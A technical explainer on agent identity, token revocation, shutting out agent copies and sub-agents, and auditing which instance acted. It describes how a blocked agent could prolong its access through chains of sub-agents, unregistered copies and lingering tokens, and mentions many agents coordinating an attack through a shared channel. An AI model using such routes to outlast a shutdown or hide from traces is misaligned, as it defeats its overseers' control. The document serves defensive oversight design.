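To split a record by model, someone has to know which model did each task. The optional model field in McGuinness's July draft can help if the attester issues a new statement after the main model changes, as the draft requires. The agent's identifier stays the same.

Tokens that the agent already has continue to name the old model. Take the lifetimes in McGuinness's example, five minutes for a statement and 30 minutes for an access token, and suppose the platform changes the model at 2:00:

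- A token issued at 1:59 names the old model until 2:29.
- If the attester breaks the rule and issues no new statement, the agent can still use one signed at 1:59 until 2:04, and the resulting token names the old model until 2:34.

The delay can last hours or longer if the agent renews its access without a new statement, as in the example of sess-9f2c, or if the attester uses long-lived statements. McGuinness recommends that authorization servers keep access tokens short-lived compared with the time between model upgrades if the receiving services rely on the model field. Tokens that last 30 minutes are probably adequate for a platform that upgrades once a month, but they can't keep the field accurate on a platform that switches models several times an hour to save money.

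The field can also mislead when it is up to date. It names the main model configured for the agent, but McGuinness allows the platform to send individual requests to other models, such as a backup when the main one is unavailable, without issuing a new statement. Suppose A1's token names the new model, but that model is overloaded when A1 corrects an invoice, so a cheaper model makes the decision. If that decision is wrong, a record based on the token would attribute the mistake to the wrong model. To split its record accurately, the platform would have to log which model handled each request.

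The draft doesn't include a shared list of model names, so two platforms may use different names for the same model. A customer comparing records from both would need to know which names match.

### Cheap names and copied reputations

An operator that doesn't like its agent's record can abandon the agent and register a new one. If replacing an agent is easy, the threat of a bad reputation does little to keep operators honest. Friedman and Resnick wrote about this problem of "cheap pseudonyms" in 2001.

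*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) turns this into an economic model of AI agents. A better reputation brings in more business but also makes cheating more profitable, because customers entrust the agent with more money. At any point, the agent can continue honestly or take what it can and start again from a worse position. Honesty is more profitable if the agent would lose more in future income and restart costs than it would gain by cheating.

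Suppose an agent with a good reputation earns $50 a week, while a newcomer earns $25 a week for its first 20 weeks and $50 after that. Starting again under a new name would cost the operator $500 in lost income, plus perhaps $5 for registration. The operator has a financial reason to steal only if it can take more than $505. Gatta and colleagues also consider requiring agents to put down a deposit that they lose for misconduct. A $1,000 deposit would raise the threshold to $1,505, but tying up that money also makes honest work more expensive.

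Forking can undermine this calculation. If the operator copies the agent and the copy keeps the good record under a separate name, the operator can steal with one and keep working with the other. Even a small theft may then be worthwhile, because the operator no longer has to spend 20 weeks rebuilding a reputation.

Copying an agent also makes the evidence about it look stronger than it is. If an agent with 98 successes in 100 tasks becomes 50 agents that each show the same record, the register appears to contain 4,900 successes in 5,000 tasks. Someone who hires ten copies to check each other's work may think they are getting ten independent opinions, but the copies share a model and a past. A register could prevent this by linking all the copies to one record and counting a theft by any of them against the rest.

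When one party uses many identities, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack, after the title of a 2002 paper by John Douceur. He argued that a network can't reliably prevent such attacks without a trusted authority to vouch for identities. An operator can use the extra identities as spare agents or as fake customers who leave good reviews.

Gatta and colleagues separate the level of a reputation, meaning how good it is, from its maturity, meaning how much evidence supports it. If an agent has a level of 98% based on 100 tasks, giving that record one-tenth weight after a change of model keeps the level at 98% but reduces the maturity to 10 tasks. This is reasonable for a good record, but a bad record needs different rules. If every change of model cleared the record, an operator whose agent had cheated customers could change the model, or just claim to have changed it, and start again.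 Mistakes caused by the old model's reasoning can count for less once the model is replaced, but theft, broken promises and ignored complaints should stay on the operator's record whichever model was running.

### What ERC-8004 does with a new model

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a public register for agents that have never dealt with each other, run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. The proposal is still a draft, but its identity and reputation registers have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Each agent gets a number and a registration file that describes it and lists the addresses where others can reach it. Customers attach their ratings to the number.

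A later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* proposal has no dedicated field for the model in either the registration file or the ratings. The owner can replace the model and keep every rating. The owner can also sell the agent, and *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, warns that the reputation goes with it. An agent could therefore have a new owner and a new model but still show the old ratings. The ledger records the sale, so a customer can check for a new owner, but it may contain no trace of the new model.

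An AI developer raised this gap in the proposal's online discussion, *ERC-8004*, pointing out that agents can behave very differently depending on their model. The reply was that services which depend on a particular model should have someone verify it, either by running the task again or by attestation, and that other services can rely on reputation. A third register was supposed to record such checks, but its developers have withdrawn it for rework, and Singh says it isn't part of the official deployment. An old reputation is also least reliable after a change of model because, as Singh warns, the earlier feedback describes the agent as it was before the update.

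Customers could separate ratings by model version without waiting for a new standard. Each rating can have up to two free-form tags, which people can filter by, so a reviewer could enter the model version as one of them. But the reviewer would usually have to take the operator's word for which model did the work, and the tags would help only if reviewers used the same names for models.

Fake reviews are a more immediate problem. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the register's activity on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base for coordinated Sybil behavior. Without those reviewers' ratings, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base would have no valid ratings left. Posting a rating typically cost about five cents on Ethereum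 and less than half a cent on the other two.

*AgentValve* (2026), which summarizes the same research, reports that more than 98% of the ratings had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. It proposes limiting how much trust can flow from honest agents to any one group, so that a cheat gains nothing by adding more fake identities to it. Singh advises counting only ratings that come from known customers or include proof of payment. On today's register, that would remove nearly all the ratings before anyone had to decide how much to discount the old model's results.

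## How can one agent, or all its copies and descendants, be shut out?

When Ines's company discovers the poisoned bug report at half past five on Tuesday, it has to deal with A1, A2, the test writer, A's snapshot and any tokens that services will still accept. The company can intervene at several points, but each intervention leaves something running.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
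| End the process | That copy's work | Its tokens, which a thief who also has the key can use; snapshots; copies and sub-agents in other processes |
| Stop attesting the instance | Token requests that need a new statement | Existing tokens, and renewals that don't need a new statement |
| Cancel the instance's tokens at the authorization server | Renewals and new tokens | Access tokens at any service that doesn't check with the server |
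| Have services check each request with the server | Use of cancelled tokens | Requests the service has already accepted; access through passwords |
| Disable the whole client | New tokens for every copy | Running processes, and existing tokens at services that don't check |

The company needs to both end A1's process and cancel its credentials. If it only ends the process, a correction that A1 has already sent to the billing service may still go through at midnight. If it only cancels A1's tokens, A1 can keep working on files that don't require a token, or log in with a password it found in one of them.

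The order matters too. Suppose the security team lists the running agents at 5:31 and starts ending them one at a time. At 5:32, A2 starts a new sub-agent, which isn't on the list. The team should first stop the platform from starting or restoring anything in Ines's session, then cancel the tokens and end the processes, and then check for agents it missed. It should also lock the snapshot so nobody restarts A from it on Wednesday.

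To retire an agent permanently, a company must also securely erase its private keys, deal with any sensitive data it held and revoke any rights it passed on, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). The coalition is an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, Amazon and IBM.

### One name, one customer or one user

McGuinness's June draft recommends that authorization servers be able to cancel all of one instance's tokens at once and refuse it new ones. The server finds the tokens by checking the current actor entry for the names of the instance and its attester. This search misses the tokens of the instance's sub-agents, which list the parent only as an earlier actor. If a server blocks sess-9f2c this way, sess-9f2c's sub-agent, sess-a114, can still access Alice's projects.

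The server issued the tokens, so it could search every layer of the chain, but the tracker is not allowed to refuse a request because of an earlier actor. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that cancelling one delegation also cancel everything further down the chain. Artis claims that a company using his design can revoke a whole chain in under 30 seconds, but he gives no measurements to support this.

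A search for A can miss a fork such as A1, because A1's chain includes A only if A1 got its token by exchanging A's. If Ines approved A1 separately, the chain would contain only Ines and A1. To find A1, the company needs the platform's record of which copies started from which snapshot.

Disabling the client shuts out every copy that gets access through it, but if the client is a vendor's product, this also affects every customer. McGuinness recommends a separate client identifier for each customer that needs to be isolated from the others. With separate identifiers, the vendor in his planner-agent example could have cut off the attacked customer without a coordinated change of credentials. Another individual draft, the IETF's *OAuth Client Lifecycle* (2026), would add a "suspended" state for clients. A suspended client would keep its identifier, so the company wouldn't have to rebuild rules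 and records that refer to it.

A company can also cut off everything that acts for one person. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard way for a security tool or login system to tell an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens. The server must then make the user log in again before it issues new ones. Revoking Ines's tokens would cut off A1, A2 and the test writer without anyone having to list them, because all three act for her. It would also log her out of other applications that use the same server. It wouldn't affect the agent that reconciles accounts every night, because that agent's tokens don't name a user. The proposal is an individual draft, and its February version was due to expire on 29 August.

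### How long access can last after a cut

Many access tokens are self-contained, so a service can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. This is fast, but the service won't find out if somebody revokes the token. Parecki says such tokens may be impossible to revoke without additional measures, so his draft only recommends revoking access tokens, though it requires servers to revoke refresh tokens.

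Take the lifetimes in McGuinness's example, 300 seconds for a statement and 1,800 seconds for an access token. Suppose the company tells the attester at 2:00 to stop vouching for an instance, but doesn't tell the authorization server:

- Just before 2:00, the attester signs a last statement.
- Just before 2:05, the instance exchanges it for an access token.
- Just before 2:35, the token expires.

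The instance can therefore keep its access for up to 35 minutes. At ten requests a second, it could make 21,000 requests. If the company also blocks the instance at the authorization server at 2:00, the limit falls to 30 minutes, because the instance can't use its last statement. An instance that isn't trying to prolong its access would have about 15 minutes left on average.

These limits assume that the instance can't renew its access without a new statement. If it can, blocking it only at the attester might have no effect until its refresh token expires. Under McGuinness's June draft, a server that cancels an instance's access must also cancel any refresh token bound to that instance.

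The delay can be longer if an intruder has taken over the attester. Blocking individual names won't help, because the intruder can sign statements for new ones. The company has to remove the attester from the client's list, but the authorization server may still be using a saved copy. McGuinness estimates the worst case by adding the time until the server refreshes its copy, the lifetime of a statement, the time the server keeps the attester's public keys, and the lifetime of an access token. If the server refreshed both the list and the keys once an hour, the total would be two hours and 35 minutes. This estimate is probably too high, because a server that has read the new list should refuse all the attester's statements, which would reduce the limit to an hour and a half.

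### How sub-agents can extend the delay

A blocked instance can extend its access by starting sub-agents. Suppose the instance in the example starts one just before its own token expires at 2:35. The sub-agent has a different name, so the attester signs a statement for it, and the authorization server exchanges the parent's token for a new one that lasts 30 minutes. Just before 3:05, the sub-agent starts its own sub-agent, which gets a new token in the same way.

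| | Latest expiry if each token lasts 30 minutes | Latest expiry if a child's token can't outlast its parent's |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked instance | 2:35 | 2:35 |
| Its sub-agent | 3:05 | 2:35 |
| Second generation | 3:35 | 2:35 |
| Third generation | 4:05 | 2:35 |

Each generation can extend access by up to half an hour. Authorization servers have to limit the length of the chain, but McGuinness's delegation profile recommends allowing at least four levels when several organizations are involved. If the blocked instance counts as the first level, its last descendant could still have access 125 minutes after the block.

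The server can prevent this by making each child token expire after 30 minutes or when the parent's token expires, whichever comes first. No descendant can then outlast the blocked instance's last token, however many generations there are. The cap has to apply to renewals too, or a child could escape it by renewing.

A delegated token can have narrower permissions than its source without having a shorter lifetime. The IETF's *DAAP* (2026), an individual draft from August, defines a delegated token as one narrower than its source "in scope, resource, lifetime, or all three". A read-only token with a new 30-minute lifetime would fit that definition. In McGuinness's July example, the sub-agent gets fewer permissions than its parent, but the sample token has no expiry time, so a developer copying it would still have to choose one.

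Capping makes delegation less convenient. A sub-agent that starts at 2:34 would get a token for one minute and then have to exchange its parent's next token for a new one of its own. A parent could avoid this by renewing its own access before starting a long job.

### Checking the 21,666 agent-hours

Artis also uses his example of 100 agents, each completing 1,000 two-minute tasks a day, to argue for shorter token lifetimes. A 15-minute token remains valid for 13 minutes after its task ends. Over 100,000 tasks, that adds up to 21,666 agent-hours a day in which a stolen token would still work.

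If each agent ran the possible maximum of 720 tasks a day, the figure would be 100 × 720 × 13 minutes, or 15,600 agent-hours. That is 28% lower, but still large. At any moment, the 100 agents would be using 100 tokens, and another 650 tokens would still be valid even though their tasks had finished.

The figure measures the opportunity for theft, not how often thieves steal tokens. It also depends on the platform getting a new token for each task and not cancelling it when the task ends. Key binding would make the leftover tokens useless to a thief, as long as the platform deletes each key when its task ends.

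Artis says credentials that expire when the task ends would bring the exposure close to zero, but his default lifetime is five minutes. If tasks take two minutes, each token stays valid for three minutes after its task ends, which adds up to 3,600 agent-hours a day. To get close to zero, the platform would have to match each token's lifetime to its task, or cancel each token when the task ends and have services check for cancellations.

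### What shorter lifetimes cost

In Artis's example, five-minute tokens wouldn't add to the issuer's work, because each task gets one token either way. But agents with longer jobs would have to renew their tokens more often. For 1,000 agents running all day, the authorization server would issue 48,000 tokens a day if each lasted 30 minutes, 288,000 at five minutes, and 1.44 million at one minute. The one-minute rate, about 17 tokens a second, would use most of the capacity of a broker that can issue 20 a second, leaving little for bursts of new agents.

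Short token lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the authorization server that issues the tokens. Suppose the server fails for ten minutes, and the agents renew their tokens at different times, each just before its token expires. With 30-minute tokens, about a third of the agents would lose access before the server recovered. With five-minute tokens, all of them would lose access within five minutes.

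Thirty minutes is too long for an agent that can change live invoices, unless the billing service receives cancellations another way. It may be acceptable for an agent that can only read code, because it means fewer interruptions.

### Asking the issuer

A service can check with the authorization server whether a token is still valid, which OAuth calls introspection. Under McGuinness's June draft, the server must report a token as inactive if someone has cancelled either that token or all of the instance's access.

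If the log searcher makes ten queries a second, checking every query would mean 600 extra requests a minute. The logging service could instead check once and save the answer for a minute, but it might then accept a token for up to a minute after it was cancelled. The delay can be longer if the cancellation takes time to spread. If it takes 30 seconds to reach the server, the service could check after 29 seconds, receive the answer that the token is valid, and accept the token until almost 90 seconds after the cancellation. McGuinness limits the total delay to the shortest of the token's life, the time the service saves an answer, and the time the cancellation takes to spread. That limit is too low because the last two delays can add up.

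The company also has to decide what happens when the issuer doesn't respond. The Coalition for Secure AI says gateways, which check requests before passing them on, must refuse requests from highly capable agents if the checks fail. There should be a safe fallback, such as stopping the agent or returning decisions to a person. For Ines's assistant, this could mean nobody corrects invoices during an outage, which seems better than accepting changes from an agent the company has just tried to stop.

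### Sending signals

The authorization server can also notify services of a cancellation without waiting for them to check. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending messages about security events from one system, the transmitter, to another, the receiver. A companion standard, CAEP, defines specific events, including the revocation of a session. Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real-time digital identity security signals* reported that both became final specifications in September 2025, along with a third standard for sharing information about risks.

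The event can name one session or describe a group. According to the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025), an event that combines several claims applies to every session that matches all of them. Ines's company could therefore tell the logging service to drop every session that belongs to both Ines and the coding assistant, without listing the copies. To stop only A1, both companies would need to use the same name for A1 or its session.

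A service that accepts self-contained tokens may have no stored session to end, but it could check each token against a list of blocked names. If tokens last at most 30 minutes, the service can remove A1 from the list 30 minutes after the authorization server stops issuing tokens to A1, because all of A1's tokens will have expired by then.

The receiver decides what to do with an event. It can adjust the user's access in response, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page. The foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that exchange these events, but products don't have to support every use it covers. Before relying on these events in an emergency, a company should send a test event to each service and time how long it takes to reject the agent.

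Signals can also confirm that a cancellation has finished. In Parecki's proposal, a success reply means only that the authorization server has accepted the request and started work, so some tokens may still be valid. The server can send a session-revoked event once it has cancelled them all, but this is optional. A security team that takes the success reply to mean that every token is cancelled could reopen the billing service too early.

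### Publishing a list

Issuers can also publish a list that shows which tokens they have cancelled. Parecki points to a separate IETF draft on token status lists as one way to revoke self-contained tokens. Each token contains its position in a list, and the issuer changes the entry at that position to cancel the token. Services download the whole list and check it themselves.

Such a list can be small. The 100 agents in Artis's corrected example would use 72,000 tokens a day. At one bit per token, a day's list would take nine kilobytes before compression. The issuer can also reuse its positions once the tokens have expired.

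If a service downloads the list every five minutes, it may accept a token for up to five minutes after it is cancelled. A signal that arrives promptly is faster, but a service that was offline when the signal went out can still find the cancellation in the list. A list also protects privacy better than introspection, because the issuer learns that the logging service downloaded the list but not which agent the service is dealing with.

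### A sub-agent whose parent has ended

The test writer is still running after A has ended, so a tool that lists only running agents wouldn't find A and might miss the test writer too. The platform should keep A's entry until all its descendants have ended and nobody can restart A from a snapshot.

The platform also needs a rule for what happens to sub-agents when their parent ends. It could end them too, which is safe but would lose the test that A1 and A2 need. It could let them finish but not renew their access. Or it could tie them to the session instead, so that the test writer continues as part of Ines's job and stops if somebody cancels it. The last rule suits the test writer best, but for a sub-agent that can change invoices, ending it with its parent is a better default.

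If the platform has no such rule, a cap on expiry times limits the damage. A's access token was due to expire at 5:10. If the test writer's token had the same limit, it would have expired before the company discovered the poisoned report, and the test writer would have needed new permission through the session to continue.

### A copy missing from the register

Suppose a developer copied A's files to a test machine at 4:50 to investigate a fault, and the copy is running there without an entry in the register. The company can't end a process it doesn't know about, but it may be able to cut off the copy's access. If the copy is using A's token, cancelling A's access stops the copy at every service that checks for cancellations. At other services, it can continue until the token expires. After that, it will need a new statement, which the attester should refuse to sign for a process that isn't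 in the register.

Neither measure works if the copy has the database password. The company would have to change the password, which would also interrupt every legitimate program that uses it. Blocking the test machine from the network would be faster, but the company could do that only if it knew which machine it was.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends automatic discovery of new and changed agents, but only in the last of three adoption phases. Companies in the earlier phases should probably assume that their registers are incomplete and change any shared passwords an agent could have read.

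### A name shared by innocent copies

If ten copies share a name and one starts sending customer records to an outside address, blocking the name stops all ten. If each copy has its own key, the company may be able to block only the tokens bound to the bad copy's key. If it can't, it could start nine replacements under new names, move the legitimate work to them and then block the old name. That keeps the work going, but the bad copy can continue sending records during the move.

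Agents sometimes share an identity by design. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that each running instance have its own identity and that companies eliminate shared accounts, but it also describes a "crew" pattern in which agents that work together share one service account. A crew is easier to set up and makes sense if its members would always be stopped together. If one member can export customer records and the others only format reports, the exporter should have its own identity.

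A company whose agent copies already share a name should decide in advance how much damage would justify blocking them all. If one of ten copies is sending out customer records, I would block all ten immediately and restart the other nine under new names. If it is only making too many harmless queries, the company can slow down all ten while it moves the other nine to new names.

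## How can investigators work out which instance acted?

By Thursday, when the customer complains about the wrong invoice, every agent in Ines's job has ended. The investigator starts with the billing service's log, which may show only that the coding assistant changed the invoice at 9:14 on Wednesday. To identify which instance made the change and what instructions it was following, the investigator needs records that link each step to the step that caused it.

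### Following a request from step to step

Engineers developed distributed tracing to debug websites where one click sets off work in dozens of programs. Each request gets a trace number, which every program involved reuses. Each piece of work gets its own step number and also records the number of its parent, the step that started it. (Engineers call a step a "span".)

W3C Trace Context, a web standard from 2020, defines how programs pass trace and step numbers to each other. A program that calls another adds a line of text to its request containing the trace number, the number of the caller's current step, and a flag that shows whether the caller may have kept a record. The receiving program keeps the trace number, creates a new step number for its own work, and sends both numbers with any calls it makes.

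Suppose Ines asks the assistant to update the tax rate in invoice.py and tidy the file's layout. Instance P starts two sub-agents, Q for the tax rate and R for the layout. All three can edit the file, and the file service records every change under the name "coding assistant". The records below all have the same trace number.

| Step | Parent step | Recorded by | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Platform | P starts work on Ines's request |
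| 2 | 1 | Platform | Q starts, to update the tax rate |
| 3 | 1 | Platform | R starts, to tidy the layout |
| 4 | 2 | File service | Coding assistant changes line 12 |
| 5 | 3 | File service | Coding assistant changes lines 30 to 60 |
| 6 | 3 | File service | Coding assistant changes line 12 |
| 7 | 1 | File service | Coding assistant changes line 1 |

Line 12 now contains the wrong tax rate. Step 6 was the last step to change that line, and its parent is step 3, so R, the layout agent, overwrote the tax agent's work. Step 3's parent is step 1, so P started R while working for Ines.

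If step 6 had lost its parent number, the trace number would still show that the change belonged to this job, but not whether P, Q or R made it. An investigator would probably suspect Q, which was assigned to update the tax rate and had already edited line 12, even though Q did not make the change.

The problem depends on which information is lost. If the record of step 3 disappeared, steps 5 and 6 would still share a parent, so the investigator would know that one agent made both changes and that it was neither P nor Q, but not that it was R or who started it. If step 6 lost its trace number, a search for the job's records would miss that change.

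Forking can make a trace ambiguous even if no record is missing. A snapshot of agent A may include the number of the step A was working on when the platform saved it. If the copies A1 and A2 both continue under that number, everything they do afterwards has the same parent step, and investigators can't tell from the trace which copy did what. To prevent this, the platform has to start a new step for each copy when restoring it.

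An overnight pause is easier to handle. Tracing tools are built for requests that mostly finish in seconds, so a platform would probably start a new trace when the agent resumes on Wednesday. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for collecting traces and logs, lets a step link to steps in other traces, so the agent's first step on Wednesday can link to its last step on Tuesday.

### Which agent does the trace name?

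OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions for naming the fields in records, so that different tools can read them. Its conventions for generative AI include fields for an agent's ID, name and description, a conversation ID, and the names of the model the program requested and the model that answered. They distinguish between creating an agent, running one and calling a tool. In the 2025 versions, OpenTelemetry classed these fields as "in development", so their names and meanings could still change.

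The agent ID field doesn't necessarily identify an instance. The example in those versions was the ID of an assistant configured through OpenAI's service, which would stay the same no matter how many copies were running. The conversation ID comes closest to identifying a session. A separate OpenTelemetry field identifies the running copy of a program, but if P, Q and R all run inside one program, they share its value. A platform that wants to trace individual agents should therefore give each instance a name and add it to every step.

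The fields for the model can supply the request-by-request log that a platform needs to split an agent's record by model version.

### Why a trace is not an audit log

Engineers keep traces to find faults and slow programs, which usually doesn't require keeping every trace. A busy company might keep one in a hundred to save storage, which gives Thursday's investigator only a 1% chance of finding the trace for a particular invoice. Some systems wait until a request has finished and keep every trace that contains an error. That wouldn't help here, because the billing service can successfully save a wrong amount without producing an error.

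An audit log has to record every action of the kinds it covers. The agents it describes must also be unable to edit or delete it, because they could otherwise remove evidence of a mistake, even without intending to deceive anyone. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete old logs along with other large files.

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) describe how such a log could work across several companies. They store audit records separately from the agent because, they argue, an agent's records of its own work can be useful but can't give outsiders proof that the agent's operator is unable to deny. In their design, services and tools also record each request as they received it, regardless of what the agent reported sending. If A1's log shows a credit of $4.80 and the billing service's log shows $480, the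 investigator can at least see the discrepancy.

The audit log also needs more detail than the file service kept. Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and arguments, the permissions in force, the time and session, and evidence of where the call's information came from. For the change to line 12, the file service recorded only the target, the operation and the name of the deployment. From the arguments, the investigator could see the tax rate R entered. The evidence about sources might show that R had copied the rate from an outdated comment elsewhere in the file.

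Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably do all three from start to finish.

### Making later changes visible

A company can make its log harder to alter by including in each record a hash of the record before it. A hash is a fingerprint like the one that can protect A1's saved state.

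Suppose somebody edits step 6 to blame Q. Step 6's hash no longer matches the one stored in step 7, so anyone who checks the log can detect the edit. But a person who controls the whole log can recompute all the later hashes, or delete the last few records without breaking any links. Another organization can detect either change if it has a copy of the latest hash, because the person who altered the log can't make the new version match that copy.

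A company can sign a record, or only a hash of it, and send it to a transparency service. The service adds it to a log that doesn't allow changes to existing entries, then returns a signed receipt. If the company later denies that the record existed or produces a different version, an investigator can use the receipt to show what the company submitted. Kühlewind and Birkholz base this part of their design on SCITT, an IETF project for such services.

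A receipt doesn't show that a record is true. If the platform falsely records that Q changed line 12 and immediately sends that record to the service, it still gets a valid receipt. Kühlewind and Birkholz address a different part of the problem with attestation, which attaches evidence about the program that produced the record and how it was configured. If that evidence is unavailable, the record can include a note that it's missing, so investigators know to give the record less weight.

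Receipts can also help with agents that no longer exist. Kühlewind and Birkholz say an agent that signs its own records should use a key bound to its short-lived workload credential, never a long-lived shared key. A1's credential may have expired minutes after A1 signed its last record. On Thursday, the investigator has to show that the record was signed before the credential expired, and a receipt with a trustworthy timestamp can help. The company also has to keep the public key and the statement that connected that key to A1.

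The draft also calls for important records to reach a transparency service before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network allows. Somebody who controls the recorder could alter a record before it reaches the service. The company should therefore get receipts for invoice changes at once, even if it sends less important records in batches.

### The AUDIT proposal

Kühlewind of Ericsson and Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT want the IETF to standardize these records. They call the effort AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). Their architecture draft, an individual proposal last updated on 7 September 2026, describes four types of record.

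| Type of record | What it contains | Example from Ines's job |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | Ines approves A1's plan |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with what limits | A gives the log searcher permission to read logs |
| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | A1 gains permission to change live invoices |
| Action | What an agent did to another system | A1 corrects an invoice |

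All four carry a shared trace number and a reference to an earlier event. Programs can pass these on in web requests or access tokens. In their draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz would extend W3C Trace Context with the agent's identity, the chain of delegation and the permissions in force.

The draft includes sample records from a calendar assistant called agent-42. They use placeholder field names and Kühlewind and Birkholz don't present them as a finished log, but they share one trace number, and reading them as one job shows what an auditor could check:

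- At 10:00, agent-42 creates a calendar event for a user, with permission to write to the calendar.
- At 10:01, agent-42 gives a sub-agent permission to send email until 10:30.
- At 10:02, the user approves a change in permissions from reading the calendar to reading and writing.

In these sample records, the assistant wrote to the calendar two minutes before the user approved writing, so either it had an earlier permission that isn't in the log or it acted without one. It also delegated permission to send email, although the records don't show it receiving that permission. An auditor would question both actions if the records were real. Neither problem would be visible in a log that contained only the calendar event.

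The samples also leave the question of instances open. "agent-42" could be a deployment, a session or one running copy.

The draft is also unclear about who writes the action records. One passage says the agent writes them, and that outside services have separate "service records". Elsewhere, the draft says action records come from the boundary where the call took effect, and its four record types don't include service records. Investigators need to know which is meant, because a record from the billing service is independent evidence about A1, while a record from A1's own platform mostly repeats the platform's account.

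Running a separate audit service may be too much for a small company. The draft lets each agent instead keep its own store and send copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. If the coding assistant and a supplier's agent later disagreed about an order, each company would have both sets of records. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in the companies than an independent store does.

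The draft also lists problems the design doesn't solve. A service can refuse to record what happened, or every operator involved can cooperate to falsify the records. The records also can't make the model behind an agent behave well. Because the records may include private conversations, the draft proposes that future standards let a company register only a hash of a conversation and keep the text to itself, which reduces the privacy risk of linkable records.

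### From a declined request to a meeting

Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, argued that system logs, tracing tools and authorization systems each capture part of what happened. Companies have no common way to connect a user's intent, the chain of delegation, the permissions and the resulting actions when different organizations hold the records. In May 2026, AUDIT's supporters asked for a "birds of a feather" session, where the IETF considers whether a subject deserves a working group.

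In an early reply on the IETF's mailing lists, Sweeney (2026), an engineer at cred.ninja, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens instead of OAuth. For example, if the log searcher logs in to an old database with a password, no actor chain reaches that database.

The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the history of Kühlewind's proposal, which gives no reason. The supporters revised their architecture, and the session took place at the November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda allowed 90 minutes, including 40 to present and discuss a proposed charter. Kühlewind had ten minutes to cover the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing. Other speakers covered the needs of individual users, companies that set up cloud services, and people who audit audio and text. The agenda excluded presentations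 of drafts with specific solutions.

The last items were questions for the room and next steps. Flanagan lists the session among the meeting's discussions of how to identify agents, but reports no decision to form a working group. For now, a company that wants AUDIT-style records has to choose its own field names and agree on them with each partner. It can start collecting the information now, because the trace numbers, permissions and approvals already exist in its systems.

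### Attribution when agents talk to each other

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why it can be hard to say which agents took part, even with many records. METR's figure of about 1,200 agents requires a way to tell runs apart. Its figure of around 700 participants also requires evidence linking particular actions to particular runs, and a definition of taking part. One agent might only read a plan on the shared channel, another might improve it, and a third might carry it out. An investigator could reasonably count all three as participants, or only the third.

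Ordinary tracing is bad at detecting this kind of cooperation because it follows only the calls that the platform knows about. Agents that are supposed to be isolated shouldn't call each other, so the platform may record each one in a separate, unlinked trace. If one agent leaves a message that a hundred others read and act on, their decisions would look independent in the traces.

An investigator would need the messages, their times, and a record of which run wrote and read each one to recover the connection. The platform should assign the names that identify runs, because if agents choose their own names on a shared channel, two agents can pick the same one, or one agent can use several. Even a complete record of the messages leaves some uncertainty about what influenced an agent and what it did. An agent that read a plan at 3:00 and followed it at 3:05 may have been about to do the same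 thing anyway, and an agent that posted "I'll do it" may never have acted.

The investigator should therefore report separate counts for different levels of participation, such as how many agents read the channel, how many posted, and how many took a prohibited action. A single total counts an agent that only read the channel the same as one that did most of the work.

### Finding the agent that caused the failure

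The failure may have begun with a different instance from the one that took the harmful action. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The airline's agent issued the ticket, but it may have done exactly what the agency's agent requested. The agency's agent may have received a request that left out "cheap". The user needs to know where the instruction changed before asking anyone for a refund.

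*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the mistake that made a task fail. The researchers collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. People read each log and marked the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have let the task succeed, along with the agent responsible. The logs already named the agent behind every step, so the study didn't test whether models could work out who acted.

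The researchers had a model search the log in three ways: reading it all at once, going through it one step at a time until it found the decisive error, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Reading the whole log at once worked better for identifying the agent, while going step by step worked better for identifying the step.

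*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) later improved on these results by having a model suggest a hidden cause for the failure, propose a small correction, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. On the part of Zhang and colleagues' dataset that came from automatically designed teams of agents, this method found the right step 47.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the baseline. On the logs from a team that people had designed, which were generally longer, it found the right step 29.3% of the time, compared with 12.1%. These experiments used models that are now more than a year old, and current models may do better. A method that picks the wrong step more than half the time can help investigators choose where to look, but it isn't reliable enough to decide who pays.

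An investigator with a snapshot can test a model's suggestion instead of relying on its prediction. Suppose the model blames P for the wrong tax rate because P told R to "make the numbers consistent". The company can restore the job to the point just before that instruction, in a test system that can't reach live invoices, and run it five times with the original wording and five times with clearer wording. If all five runs with the original wording fail and all five with clearer wording succeed, the wording probably mattered. If the wording made no difference, the chance that all five failures would be in the runs with the original wording is 1 in 252.

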